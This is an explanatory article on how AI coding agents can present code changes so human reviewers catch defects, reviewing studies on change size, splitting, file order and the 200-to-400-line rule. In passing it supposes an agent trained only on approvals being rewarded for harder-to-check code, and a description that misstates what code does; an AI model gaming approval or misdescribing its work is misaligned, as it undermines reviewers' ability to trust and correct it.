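# How AI coding agents can make code changes that people can review

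## What code review asks of a reader, and what coding agents change

In code review, a programmer other than the author reads a change to a program before it joins the main code. Review began with formal inspections, which Michael Fagan described in 1976. People with assigned roles met, worked through checklists and recorded defects. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) traces how review became less formal after that. Votta found that people noticed most defects while reading alone, before the meeting. Open-source projects moved review onto mailing lists, and GitHub, a code-hosting site that opened in 2008, popularised the form most programmers now know. Bacchelli (2022) reports that Microsoft and Google review most of their code changes.

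AI coding agents are programs, built on large language models, that read a codebase, edit files, run tests and submit the result, with varying amounts of human direction. They write code faster than people can check it. A team that uses them can find more reviewers, leave some code unread, or make each change easier to read. How easy a change is to read depends largely on how the agent presents its work.

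### One change, from diff to merge

Suppose a to-do list application has no way to reorder tasks, and a programmer wants users to be able to drag them. The programmer writes a function in one file and calls it from another. The *diff* is the set of lines added, deleted and altered, shown against the old code:

```
tasks.py
+ def move_task(tasks, source, target):
+     if source < 0 or source > len(tasks):
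+         return
+     task = tasks.pop(source)
+     tasks.insert(target, task)

screen.py
  def on_drop(event):
-     show_message("Reordering is not supported")
+     move_task(tasks, event.end, event.start)
      redraw()
```

In a diff, a plus marks a new line, a minus marks a deleted one, and unmarked lines give context. The programmer saves the diff with a message, such as "Let users reorder tasks by dragging", as a *commit*, one recorded step in the project's history. One or more commits submitted together for review make a *pull request*, or PR. Some companies call a pull request a changelist or, confusingly, a diff.

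*A Roadmap for Modern Code Review*, a survey by Yang, Gao and colleagues of 327 studies published between 2013 and 2025, describes what usually happens next. Someone assigns reviewers, who attach comments to particular lines. The author revises the code and replies. When the reviewers are satisfied, they approve the change, and the author *merges* it into the main code. In this example, a reviewer might ask for a test of `move_task`, the author would add one in a second commit, and the reviewer would approve. If a coding agent had produced most of the code, this would be an *agent-written change*, no matter who submitted it.

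### What review is for

Programmers most often say they review code to find defects. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft, and 44% said finding defects was their main reason. For 39%, the main reason was to improve the code in ways that don't affect correctness, such as making it more readable or removing dead code. Fewer gave priority to finding better solutions, spreading knowledge, keeping the team aware of changes or sharing ownership of the code.

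The comments reviewers wrote had a different balance. Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 of them and found that 29% were about code improvements and 14% were about defects. Most of the defect comments concerned simple logic errors, such as a missed corner case.

*What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) distinguishes functional defects, which may make the program fail when it runs, from "evolvability" defects, which make the code harder to understand or modify, more prone to error, or less compliant with standards. Most later writers call evolvability defects maintainability issues. Excluding false alarms, these made up 77% of the findings in nine industrial reviews and 85% in 23 student reviews. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Fine-Grained Review Comment Classification* (2025) reports that Beller and colleagues found 75%.

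These percentages are shares of the problems reviewers found, not of all the problems in the code. The developers in Mäntylä and Lassenius's study had tested their code before review, and testing removes functional defects but doesn't fix bad names or tangled structure. But Bacchelli and Bird's programmers said that finding defects requires more understanding of a change than any other purpose of review, and some interviewees complained of colleagues who commented on formatting and missed real mistakes. The low share of functional findings therefore probably reflects both good testing and shallow reading, but the percentages don't show how much each contributed.

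Maintainability comments are still useful. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment by Bandi and colleagues on two systems that did the same job, in which adding a feature took 28% longer in the worse-structured system and fixing errors took 36% longer. AI reviewers may focus on different problems than human reviewers do. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) classified reviews by CodeRabbit, a commercial AI reviewer, and found that 75.9% addressed functional issues, roughly the reverse of the human proportions.

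Review also settles who is accountable for the code. In interviews for *Engagement in Code Review* (2025), engineers described accountability in peer review as a kind of social contract with their team. When a language model reviewed their code, they were accountable only to their own professional standards. Agents that write code strain the author's side of the same contract. A human author has a record that colleagues know and can usually explain a decision. In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) point out that reviewers can learn a person's strengths and weaknesses, whereas a language model's competence is uneven and varies from one attempt to the next.

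### Why reading a change is hard

The to-do list change contains two defects. Python numbers list positions from zero, so a list of three tasks has positions 0, 1 and 2. The check in `move_task` accepts position 3, and the program crashes when it tries to remove a task that does not exist. A reviewer who knows Python can catch this by reading only that function.

The other defect is in the call. `move_task` takes the starting position first and the destination second, but `on_drop` passes them in the reverse order. A user who drags the first task to third place will see the third task move to first place. Neither file looks wrong alone. This is a *delocalized defect*, which a reader can find only, or far more easily, by combining knowledge of several separate parts of the code. The example is based on one in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*,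 by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, who gave reviewers code that let users rearrange the columns of a file browser.

*Review effectiveness* is the share of the defects in a change that the reviewer finds, and *review efficiency* is the number of defects found per hour. If a reviewer spots the faulty check after six minutes and stops, effectiveness is 50% and efficiency is ten defects an hour. If the reviewer continues for another fourteen minutes and also finds the swapped positions, effectiveness rises to 100% but efficiency falls to six defects an hour. A team that measures only efficiency would prefer the first review, even though it missed the worse bug.

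*Working memory* is the part of human memory that holds items briefly while a person works with them. It holds few items, though people can fit more in by grouping several into one, as a reader groups words into a phrase. To notice the swapped positions, a reviewer has to remember the order that `move_task` expects while reading the call. That is easy when the two are a few lines apart, but much harder when a dozen other files lie between them. *Cognitive load* is the demand that a task places on working memory, and it depends on both the task and the person. Adding long numbers in the head is harder than adding short ones, and harder for a young child than for an older student. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) summarises earlier research as finding that large or multi-file changes often exceed what working memory can hold.

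Baum and colleagues tested the connection with 50 participants, mostly professional developers, 45 of whom took a working-memory test. Those with greater capacity tended to find more of the delocalized defects, but capacity had almost no association with finding other defects. The link was moderate and other factors influenced it, so the result doesn't justify choosing reviewers by memory test. It is consistent with the idea that memory limits how well reviewers relate distant parts of the code but matters little for spotting a bad line.

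A reviewer also has to judge what the program will now do, and a diff shows only what changed. The seven changed lines don't show whether `event.start` counts from zero or one, or whether the application saves the new order to disk. If it doesn't, the old order will return at the next launch, and the diff can't show the defect because it is a missing line of code. In Bacchelli and Bird's study, 91% of respondents said that unfamiliar files take longer to review, and one explained that a small change in unfamiliar code often means reading far more than the change itself. Reviewers in the study coped by running the code, sending emails, and quite often walking over to ask the author.

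### The arithmetic of the bottleneck

Some illustrative numbers show how quickly agents can exhaust a team's capacity to read. Take a reviewer who has 1.5 hours a day for review and reads 400 changed lines an hour. That reviewer gets through 600 lines a day. If a team's agents write 3,000 lines a day, the team needs five such reviewers. In general:

reviewers = (lines written per day × share of lines read) ÷ (review hours per day × lines read per hour)

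The assumptions are, if anything, generous. An hour and a half a day is 7.5 hours a working week, near the top of the two to eight hours that about 70% of developers reported spending on review in a 2019 survey cited by Bacchelli. Reading speed varies more. Mäntylä and Lassenius's students spent an average of 88 minutes preparing to review an average of 188 lines, or about 130 lines an hour. Baum and colleagues showed each participant 754 lines, some of them unchanged context, and the median participant took 84 minutes, or roughly 540 lines an hour. The same 3,000 lines would need 16 reviewers at the students' pace and four at the faster pace. These speeds are not recommended rates, and both groups were reading code they didn't work on every day.

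| Case | Lines to read per day | Lines read per hour | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3,000 | 400 | 5 |
| Agents write 40% fewer lines for the same work | 1,800 | 400 | 3 |
| Changes are easier to read, so reading is 25% faster | 3,000 | 500 | 4 |
| Both | 1,800 | 500 | 2.4 |
| 60% of the lines go unread | 1,200 | 400 | 2 |

The last row requires the least reviewing but lets more defects through. Suppose the 3,000 lines contain 100 defects, spread evenly, and reviewers find half the defects in whatever they read. Two reviewers who cover 40% of the lines will then find 20 defects, where five reviewers would have found 50. A team can do better by skipping only the changes where a mistake would do little harm, but it has to know which changes those are.

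Similarly, the faster reading in the third row helps only if effectiveness doesn't fall too far. Two reviewers could cover all 3,000 lines by reading 1,000 an hour. But if that cut their effectiveness from 50% to 20%, they would find the same 20 defects as the pair who skipped most of the code, despite nominally reviewing every line.

The saving in the second row is real only when the agent leaves out code the task didn't require. An agent can also cut lines by compressing the same logic, and very compressed code can take longer to read per line.

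### What the agent can choose

An agent has four choices to make about the form of a change, apart from whether the code is correct.

The first is *size*. An agent asked to add reordering might also rename variables in `screen.py` and reformat the file. Changing more code than the task requires is called *over-editing*. Here it would make the swapped positions harder to spot, because they would be on one line among forty.

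*Splitting* means dividing the work into commits and pull requests. A *tangled change* mixes edits made for different purposes, and *untangling* divides it into parts that each serve one purpose. An agent can also submit *stacked pull requests*, a series of small pull requests that each build on the one before and get their own review. More splitting can make a defect harder to notice. If `move_task` arrived in one pull request and the call to it in the next, each half of the delocalized defect would look harmless to its reviewer.

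The *order* in which the reviewer sees the parts also matters. The reviewer has less to remember when the function comes directly before its call, as in the diff above, than when an alphabetical file listing puts other files between them.

The last is *explanation*, which covers commit messages, the pull request's description, and notes on particular lines. A note that `source` is where the drag begins would give the reviewer something to check the call against. A description stating that the code "moves the task from where the drag starts to where it ends" would correctly describe the intention but not what the code does, and a reviewer who trusted it would have less reason to check the code.

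### Reviewability and approval

*Reviewability* is how well a competent reviewer with limited time can tell whether a change is right and find what is wrong with it. Ram, Sawant and colleagues gave the first evidence-based definition in *What Makes a Code Change Easier to Review* (2018). They surveyed the literature, interviewed ten developers and collected reviewers' ratings of 98 real changes, and concluded that a reviewable change is well explained, properly sized, self-contained and consistent with the project's style. Their evidence covers how easy reviewers felt a change was to review but not how many defects they caught, and a change can feel easy to review because its defect is well hidden.

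Ram and colleagues also found that reviewability differs substantially from acceptance. One of their examples is a pull request to Mockito, a Java testing library, that mixed three unrelated issues and had a commit history full of meaningless intermediate steps. The reviewers asked the contributor to rework it over several rounds and eventually accepted it. The merge record shows a success but not the effort it took. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) likewise argues that merge outcomes alone are not enough to understand agent-written pull requests.

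A worse problem with measuring approval is that a reviewer can approve a change without noticing its bug. The to-do list change could come with a confident description, tidy names and a passing test that calls `move_task` directly with the positions in the right order. A busy reviewer could approve it in two minutes. It would score well on acceptance and speed, but users' tasks would still jump the wrong way. If the change instead put the function beside its call and stated which position comes first, the reviewer could see the mistake and might quickly, and correctly, reject it.

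In an experiment described in *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 developers whether to accept proposed revisions to code. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that greater complexity made the developers more likely to accept incorrect revisions, while labeling the code as written by a human or an AI had no statistically supported effect. An agent that learned only from approvals could therefore be rewarded for writing code that is harder to check.

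Pull requests without comments are also hard to interpret. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) cites research in which 64.7% of pull requests had no comments, but some of those reviewers may have read carefully and found nothing to add. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) counted such pull requests as unreviewed, and acknowledged that they could not distinguish silent approval from no review in their data. Testing whether a reviewer would have caught a defect requires a timed review of a change whose defects are known beforehand, but not to the reviewer.

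## Controlled experiments on the size, splitting and order of a change

Researchers can test whether the form of a change affects what reviewers catch by planting bugs in code, showing it to reviewers in different forms and counting the bugs each reviewer reports. Four experiments published between 2015 and 2022 come close to this design. They give good evidence that reviewers find a smaller share of the bugs in larger changes, and some evidence that reviewers miss more bugs in the file they see last. They are mostly inconclusive about whether splitting a change helps reviewers find more bugs.

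### Size

The working-memory experiment by Baum and colleagues also compared small and large changes. The researchers added bugs to three real changes to jEdit, an open-source text editor written in Java. The small change is the column-rearranging feature behind the to-do list example. Large change A moves file operations from an old programming interface to a new one, and large change B lets users combine two kinds of text search.

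The 50 participants reviewed all three changes in a web browser, with the old code beside the new. They could expand an excerpt to see the whole function around it but couldn't open the rest of the program. They were asked to find only correctness bugs and had no time limit.

| Change | Files | Lines shown | Defects | Mean found | Effectiveness | Mean minutes | Defects per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
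| Small | 2 | 31 | 3 | 1.76 | 59% | 8.5 | 12.4 |
| Large A | 7 | 490 | 9 | 3.16 | 35% | 23.9 | 7.9 |
| Large B | 7 | 233 | 10 | 3.50 | 35% | 26.9 | 7.8 |

The last column divides the mean number of bugs found by the mean time. Baum and colleagues instead averaged each reviewer's own rate, which gives fast reviewers more weight, and got 15.7 bugs an hour for the small change and 9.5 for the large ones. Either way, the hourly rates partly reflect how many bugs there were per line. The small change had one bug for every 10 lines, change B one for every 23 and change A one for every 54, so a reviewer who took the same care with every change would still find bugs fastest in the small one. Comparing effectiveness avoids that problem, but is fair only if the bugs were equally hard to spot.

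The researchers therefore compared one type of bug that appeared in both sizes of change, a call that passes two arguments in the wrong order. In the small change, 38 of the 50 reviewers (76%) found it. Change A contained two such calls. 19 reviewers (38%) found one, and 16 (32%) found the other.

The statistical test counts only reviewers who caught one swap and missed the other. Of the 25 people who reviewed change A straight after the small change, ten caught the swap in the small change but missed the first swap in change A, and nobody did the reverse. If the size of the change made no difference, each of those ten results would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all ten going this way would be 1 in 1,024. For change A's second swap, the split was 11 to 0. Among the 25 people who reviewed change A last, the splits were 10 to 1 and 12 to 1. All four results remain statistically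 significant after correcting for multiple tests.

The published averages also allow a breakdown by type of defect:

| Share of defects found | Small | Large A | Large B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delocalized defects | 76% | 35% | 21% |
| Other defects | 50% | 35% | 41% |

Most of the loss was in delocalized defects, which require a reader to connect separate parts of the code. This result is tentative because each change had only one to three of these defects and, apart from the swaps, nobody matched them for difficulty.

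The working-memory scores are consistent with this. Reviewers' scores had a correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.24 with the number of delocalized defects they found, and -0.01 with the number of other defects. If there were no ties, a tau of 0.24 would mean that the reviewer with the higher score also found more delocalized defects in 62% of pairs of reviewers, compared with 50% by chance. Time spent reviewing correlated more strongly with the number of delocalized defects found, at 0.44.

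That doesn't establish that large changes overload people's memory. If they did, the performance of reviewers with lower scores should have dropped the most between the small change and the large ones, and the researchers found no reliable sign of this. Reviewers may simply have paid less attention. They spent about 16 seconds a line on the small change, 7 on change B and 3 on change A. Some of that difference is reasonable, because change A contained a lot of moved code and the small change was everyone's introduction to the task. But reviewers who took longer found more bugs, about one for every extra 15 minutes. A prize draw may also have encouraged skimming, since only people with an above-median number of defects per hour could win.

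#### Fatigue and dropouts

The small change always came first because it doubled as a warm-up. This is the experiment's main weakness, since reviewers seem to have tired during the session. Half of them saw large change A before large change B, and half saw them in the reverse order. From the first large review to the second, the mean time fell from 30.0 to 20.7 minutes and the mean number of defects found fell from 3.68 to 2.98. Because time fell proportionally more, defects found per hour rose from 7.4 to 8.6. If reviewers were also fresher for the small change than for the first large one, fatigue explains part of the gap in the table that seems to be due to size.

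The results for the swapped arguments suggest that fatigue explains little of the drop in detection after the first review. Reviewers who saw change A second found its two swaps 9 and 8 times out of 25. Those who saw it third, after another large review, found them 10 and 8 times. It would be strange for fatigue to halve detection between the first and second reviews and then have no effect between the second and third. Practice with the tool and the code should also have helped in the later reviews. A sharp early loss of interest is still possible, and only an experiment that randomised the position of the small change could rule it out.

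Of the 92 people who submitted the small review, 24 dropped out during the first large review and 13 during the second. On average, those who dropped out had less reviewing practice than those who stayed and had done worse on the small change. The results therefore describe people who were willing to finish a large review, and leave out those who at work could give up on one and still approve it.

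The experiment is good evidence that larger, more complex changes make reviewers less effective, probably by a lot. It doesn't separate the effect of the number of lines from the effect of complexity. Reviewers saw twice as many lines in change A as in change B, but change B had more complicated logic, and they found the same share of the defects in each. An agent that shortens a diff without making it easier to understand may therefore help reviewers less than the drop in line count suggests.

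### Splitting

The small jEdit change was small because the feature was small. An agent that splits a 500-line change into ten pieces also produces small diffs, but the pieces may depend on each other. Baum and colleagues asked what happens when a team can get small changes only by dividing the work unnaturally, but their experiment doesn't answer this. Two other experiments did divide changes, but both used tangled changes, which have natural places to split.

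In *Partitioning Composite Code Changes to Facilitate Code Review*, Tao and Kim (2015) gave 18 computer science students 12 tangled changes, averaging 38 lines, from four open-source Java projects. Each student reviewed six changes through an ordinary list of files and six through a list of "slices", each containing related edits. Half the students saw each change as files and half saw it as slices. A program made the slices, and the researchers used only changes that it had divided exactly as human judges did. The experiment therefore tested only good splits, and a poor split could make review worse than no split at all.

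The students answered questions about each change, such as what it was for or which edits failed to follow the pattern of the rest, rather than hunting for a known number of bugs. Their mean score rose from 7.94 with files to 9.40 with slices, an 18% improvement that is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). They also took longer with slices, 40.6 minutes instead of 35.9. That slowdown could easily be due to chance, but some of the improvement in scores may have come from longer reading, because students earned nearly the same number of points per hour with files (13.3) as with slices (13.9).

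One question did involve a real bug. A developer on Ant, a tool for building software, had renamed a parameter but left the old name in the line that used it. The project's tests passed, and the developer fixed the mistake later. The sliced version separated this edit from the rest of the change, which might have made the mistake easier to spot. Tao and Kim report only total scores, so it isn't clear whether more students caught the bug in that version.

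#### One pull request or two

di Biase, Bruntink and colleagues (2019), in *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, did count planted bugs. Their 28 participants were 12 professional developers, 6 PhD students and 10 master's students. The program was JPacman, a version of the arcade game with about 3,000 lines of Java. Everyone first added three small features to it, to get to know the code. They then reviewed about 100 changed lines in seven files, which gave one of the game's enemies new behaviour and also moved a method shared by all the enemies into their parent class. Half the participants received this as one tangled pull request and half as two, one for each purpose. The code contained three planted bugs.

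| Outcome | One tangled pull request | Two separate pull requests | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defects found, all 14 reviewers | 20 of 42 (48%) | 17 of 42 (40%) | 0.6 |
| False alarms | 6 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Suggested improvements | 7 | 19 | 0.4 |
| Mean review time | 14.2 minutes | 13.4 minutes | 0.66 |

Answers to questions about the purpose of the change didn't differ reliably either, although the participants who got two pull requests rated the work as better structured.

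These results are only weak evidence that splitting doesn't help, because the experiment was likely to detect only a large benefit. With 14 people in each group and widely varying scores, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0.8 fewer defects found per reviewer with two pull requests to about 0.4 more. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a gain only if the true gain was at least about 0.8 defects per reviewer, which would raise effectiveness from 48% to roughly 75%.

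Even a rise to 75% was hardly possible, because it would mean finding more than two of the three bugs on average, and only one of the 28 participants found the third. Unless splitting the change also made the third bug easier to find, the experiment was almost certain to show no gain. Detecting a rise of ten percentage points with bugs like these would take nearly 200 people.

The size of the program matters too. The reviewers had just worked on JPacman, which has 3,000 lines, and a person can learn much of a program that size in an hour, so separating two purposes in a 100-line change saves a reader little effort. Separating them could matter far more in a 1,000-line change to a program that nobody knows in full, and di Biase and colleagues acknowledge that larger changes might give different results.

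The reduction in false alarms is promising, but the evidence for it is weaker than the reported p-value suggests. Six reviewers of the tangled version raised one false alarm each, compared with one reviewer of the separated version. Fisher's exact test, which suits counts this small, gives p = 0.08. The researchers also tested several outcomes without correcting for the number of tests. Their conclusion lists a higher number of suggested improvements as another benefit of splitting, but that difference has a p-value of 0.4, so chance could easily have produced it.

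Screen recordings suggest that the false alarms may have come from judging edits without opening related files. One reviewer of the tangled version complained that only one class used a certain method, when other classes used it too. Reviewers of the separated version more often opened related files first, which would prevent that kind of mistake. Doing so also takes time, which may be why they finished no sooner.

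The two experiments support having agents separate edits that serve different purposes, mostly because separation seems to help understanding and showed no clear sign of harm. They don't support splitting a single feature into a stack of dependent pull requests. Neither experiment tested a delocalized defect whose two halves were in separate changes.

### Order

Code review tools generally list files alphabetically, and many reviewers follow the list. Bacchelli reports that in one dataset, reviewers began with the top file in more than half of the reviews, and almost 40% of moves between files went to the next one down. An author who can change the order of the list therefore has some influence, though far from complete, over what people read first.

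In 2017, Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, in *On the Optimal Order of Reading Source Code Changes for Review*, proposed a theory of which orders are better. It came from watching and surveying reviewers, and it has six principles:

1. Keep related parts of the change as close together as possible.
2. Show information before the reader needs it.
3. If those two principles conflict, keep related parts together.
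4. Once some parts form a close group, move the group around as a single unit.
5. Two parts are closest when both fit on the screen at once.
6. Follow rules that the reviewer can understand, and make the groups visible.

Suppose an agent's change to the to-do list has three parts. Part *a* adds the `move_task` function in `tasks.py`, part *b* calls it in `screen.py`, and part *c* corrects an unrelated label in `settings.py`. The orders *a, b, c* and *c, a, b* both keep the function next to its call, so both are better than *a, c, b*. The order *b, a, c* also keeps them together, but the reader sees the call before learning which position the function expects first, so under the second principle *a* should come before *b*. Alphabetical order gives *b, c, a*, which shows the call first and then separates it from the function. The theory doesn't rank every pair of orders, such as *a, b, c* and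 *c, a, b*.

#### A test of the theory

The jEdit experiment tested these principles on the two large changes. The researchers arranged each change in one of the best orders according to the theory and in one of the worst, both with files kept whole and with files broken up, which made four versions of each change. Each reviewer saw change A in one of these versions and change B in a different one.

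With files kept whole, the median reviewer found 8.7 defects an hour in the good order and 5.5 in the bad one. The difference is large, but it comes from 18 people and has a p-value of 0.11. With files broken up, the median was also higher in the good order, at 9.4 against 7.0, but the mean was slightly higher in the bad one. In the remaining comparison, between the two bad orders, the medians were almost equal, which fits the theory's prediction of at most a small difference.

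Reviewers did notice the order. When asked which large change had the more complicated structure, 26 reviewers chose the one in the worse order, 13 chose the other and 11 saw no difference. One called the bad order "pure code chaos". But reviewers split more evenly on which change they had understood better, with 22 choosing the one in the better order and 18 the other.

Baum and colleagues concluded that they couldn't tell whether order affects efficiency. They had calculated that they needed at least 60 participants for a single pooled analysis, but they ended up with 50 and had to split them into three groups because dropouts had left the groups unbalanced.

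The paper also reports that 23 of the 37 people who quit during a large review were looking at a bad order. That is about what chance would produce, because one of the three comparisons used two bad orders, so nearly two-thirds of all the large reviews showed a bad order. The figure therefore doesn't show that bad orders drive reviewers away.

#### First file and last file

*First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) studied the effect of a file's position in a change, whereas the theory concerns which parts are next to each other. The researchers wrote a change with five Java files of 44 to 63 lines each, and put one bug in the first file and another in the last. About half of the 106 participants saw the same change with those two files swapped. The researchers renamed the files so that the list was alphabetical either way, and made sure that each of the two files could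 be understood without the other.

One bug was a missed corner case. According to a comment, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should get a 10% discount, but the code gave it only to levels 3 and 4. The other bug was a missing `break`, the Java statement that ends one case in a list of alternatives. Without it, the program calculated the shipping cost for the UK and then also ran the default case, which doubled that cost.

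| Bug | Found when in the first file | Found when in the last file | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) | 25 points |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) | 9 points |
| Both together | 60 of 106 (57%) | 42 of 106 (40%) | 17 points |

When the file containing the corner-case bug came first, 61% of reviewers (34 of 56) found the bug, compared with 36% (18 of 50) when it came last. The difference is about 25 percentage points, with a wide 95% confidence interval of about 6 to 43 points. Reviewers were therefore 41% less likely to find the bug when its file came last. The paper's headline figure is 64% because it compares odds, the number of reviewers who found the bug divided by the number who missed it, which fell from 1.55 to 0.56.

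For the missing `break`, the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.35), but the confidence interval runs from about 10 points in favour of the last file to 28 points in favour of the first, so a large effect remains possible. The data therefore can't support the statement in the paper's abstract that position didn't affect participants for this bug.

Fregnan and colleagues suggest that the two bugs take different amounts of effort to find. A reader can recognise a missing `break` as a familiar pattern, but has to compare the code with its documentation to catch the wrong discount. This is plausible, and would mean that position matters most for bugs that require close reading. But the difference between the 25-point and 9-point effects is small enough to be due to chance.

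The evidence that position has some effect is stronger when both bugs are counted. Every participant saw one bug in the first file and one in the last. Of the 50 who found exactly one bug, 34 found the one in the first file and 16 the one in the last. If position made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1.5% of the time. Participants also kept the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes, compared with 6.1 for the last. Most didn't believe that position had affected them (73% for the corner case and 76% for the missing `break`), so asking reviewers whether the order of files matters to them is a poor way to find out.

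#### How much position matters

In 2022 Derek Jones reanalysed the data in a post on the blog Shape of Code, *Impact of number of files on number of review comments*. Jones agreed that reviewers were more likely to find the bug in the first file, and estimated that coming first helped as much as three years of Java experience. But the model explained almost none of the variation in who found which bug, and Jones concluded that the effects were tiny compared with whatever else was involved.

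Jones is right that a bug's position does little to predict whether a particular reviewer will find it, but the effect can still be important. When each result is either found or missed, even a big difference in rates explains little of the variance. For the corner case, the drop from 61% to 36% explains about 6% of the variance. Yet over 100 such reviews, moving that bug from the first file to the last would let it through about 25 more times. Reordering files takes an agent almost no work, so the effect can be worth acting on even if reviewers' skill and luck matter much more.

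Fregnan and colleagues also looked for this pattern outside the laboratory, in 219,476 pull requests from 138 Java projects on GitHub. Of these, 26,685 had comments from humans. In pull requests with up to ten files, files further down the list received fewer comments. This held after the researchers accounted for the number of changed lines, the number of commenters and whether the file contained tests, which attract fewer comments and tend to come late in alphabetical order. Shape of Code puts the decline at about 16% per file, so the fifth file would get about half as many comments as the first.

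Review comments are weaker evidence than planted bugs, because a later file may contain fewer problems or matter less to the project, and the data include no measure of importance. Reviewers also sometimes comment once and expect the author to fix similar cases further down, although a check of 100 pull requests found this in only eight. The experiment avoids these problems because the same files appeared in different positions, and the two kinds of evidence agree. *Does Order Matter?* extends the question to bugs that surface after a merge.

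The findings on position also help an agent choose between orders that are equally good under the ordering theory. In the to-do list change, both *a, b, c* and *c, a, b* keep the function beside its call. An agent should choose *a, b, c*, because a mistake in reordering tasks would do more harm than a mistake in a label, and reviewers look harder at what comes first. No experiment has tested this rule of grouping related parts and then putting the riskiest group first, but none of the results conflict with it.

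### Unfamiliar code, planted bugs and human authors

In ordinary review, people often know the program and can ask the author what a line is for. None of the jEdit participants had ever contributed to jEdit, and Fregnan's team invented their change so that nobody could know it. This unfamiliarity may exaggerate the effects of size and order, since someone who already knows what `move_task` expects doesn't have to remember it from one file to the next. But teams that rely heavily on agents may review a lot of code that none of them wrote, which would make the experiments closer to their work than to most teams' work when the experiments were run.

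The density of bugs was also unusual. The jEdit changes contained 22 defects in 754 lines, and one participant remarked, "I am rarely exposed to code that bad". Finding bugs frequently gives a reviewer good reason to keep looking, so someone who has approved twenty correct changes in a row could lose concentration much sooner than these participants did. The researchers also chose which bugs to plant. Some, such as misspelled messages and missing boundary checks, are easy to describe and score. A feature that does the wrong thing because the author misunderstood the request is harder to plant, and a reviewer who sees only the diff may be unable to detect it.

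No participant in any of the four experiments reviewed a change written by an AI agent. The experiment by Singh and colleagues suggests that the AI label alone may not matter much, but the code itself could still differ in ways that affect review. If agents make fewer mistakes within a single function but more about how distant parts of a program fit together, a larger share of their bugs will be delocalized, and the jEdit results suggest that increasing the size of a change would then harm review more. To test this, researchers could take large agent-written changes with known bugs, including some that span two files, and randomly assign reviewers to see each change whole, split by purpose or divided into a stack.

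## What records of past reviews show about size, position and missed defects

The most common advice about the size of a change is to review no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time. This advice comes from records of everyday reviews at one company, not from an experiment. Such records can cover thousands of reviews of real code with naturally occurring defects. But they don't show how many defects a change contained, so researchers have to infer what reviewers missed.

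### Where the 200-to-400-line rule comes from

Jason Cohen, who founded the code review tool company Smart Bear Software, studied reviews at Cisco in 2006. He summarized the study in AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*. Over ten months, 50 developers reviewed every change to MeetingPlace, Cisco's teleconferencing software, before it entered version control. Their review tool, Smart Bear's Code Collaborator, recorded the lines under review, the hours spent and the defects people logged. Cohen told Dr. Dobb's, a programming magazine, that this was production code and not an academic exercise.

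The study covered 2,500 reviews and 3.2 million lines of code, an average of 1,280 lines per review. That is more than three times the limit the study is known for, so either some very large reviews raise the average or the total includes more than changed lines. According to a post on mikeconley.ca about the full account in Cohen's book, the researchers counted defects in a sample of only 300 reviews because the tool's defect data weren't fully reliable.

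Cohen plotted the size of each review against its *defect density*, the number of defects found per thousand lines. Density fell steeply once reviews passed 200 lines. Cohen concluded that 200 lines is a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum.

This treats density as a measure of review effectiveness. That works when two people review the same code, because whoever finds more defects has also found a larger share of them. It doesn't work across different changes, as two invented reviews show:

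| | Small review | Large review |
|---|---|---|
| Lines | 200 | 1,000 |
| Defects present | 10 | 10 |
| Defects found | 5 | 8 |
| Defects found per thousand lines | 25 | 8 |
| Effectiveness | 50% | 80% |

On Cohen's chart the large review would look three times worse, although its reviewer missed two defects and the other reviewer missed five.

The example assumes that the larger change has fewer defects per line, which is quite possible. It might be mostly moved code, for instance. Cohen suggests expecting at least 50 defects per thousand lines in new code and perhaps 20 to 30 in mature code. If Cisco's larger reviews contained more mature code, defect density could have halved even if reviewers read just as carefully.

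The shape of the curve is misleading too, because the number of lines is on one axis and in the denominator of the other. Suppose every reviewer reports exactly five defects, whatever the size of the change. Density would be 50 defects per 1,000 lines for a 100-line change, 25 for 200 lines, 12.5 for 400 and 5 for 1,000. On a chart, the curve would fall steeply and then flatten, and it would seem to bend somewhere in the low hundreds. These reviewers may well be missing more defects in larger changes, but they don't start reviewing differently at 200 or 400 lines. A density curve therefore can't show exactly where a review becomes too big, although Cohen wrote that the data do.

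A plot of defects found per hour avoids this problem. *Proof your thousand-line pull requests result in more bugs* (2020), a blog post about the study, reports that the hourly rate began to fall above 300 lines and fell significantly above 500. Cohen's summary puts the change at a smaller size, with a typical rate of about 15 defects an hour and higher rates only below 150 lines. As in the jEdit experiment, the hourly rate also depends on how many defects the code contains, so it can't show what reviewers missed either.

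#### Limits on speed and time

Cohen also advised reviewers to read no faster than 400 to 500 lines an hour. When reviewers went faster than 450 lines an hour, defect density was below average in 87% of cases, according to the book as quoted in a post on mikeconley.ca.

Finding defects slows a review down, so cause and effect could run the other way. Suppose 400 lines take 40 minutes to read and each defect takes two minutes to write up. A reviewer who finds nothing covers 600 lines an hour. One who reads with the same care but finds ten defects takes an hour, and so covers only 400. The 87% is also hard to interpret without the matching figure for all reviews. If a few reviews with many defects pull the average up, most reviews will be below average at any speed. Reading very fast must harm a review at some point, but these figures don't show where.

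The article then wrongly derives a 60-minute maximum for a review from its other two limits, which are 400 lines at once and 400 lines an hour. Someone who reads 400 lines at 200 an hour obeys both limits and takes two hours. The speed limit sets a minimum time, which is an hour for a 400-line change.

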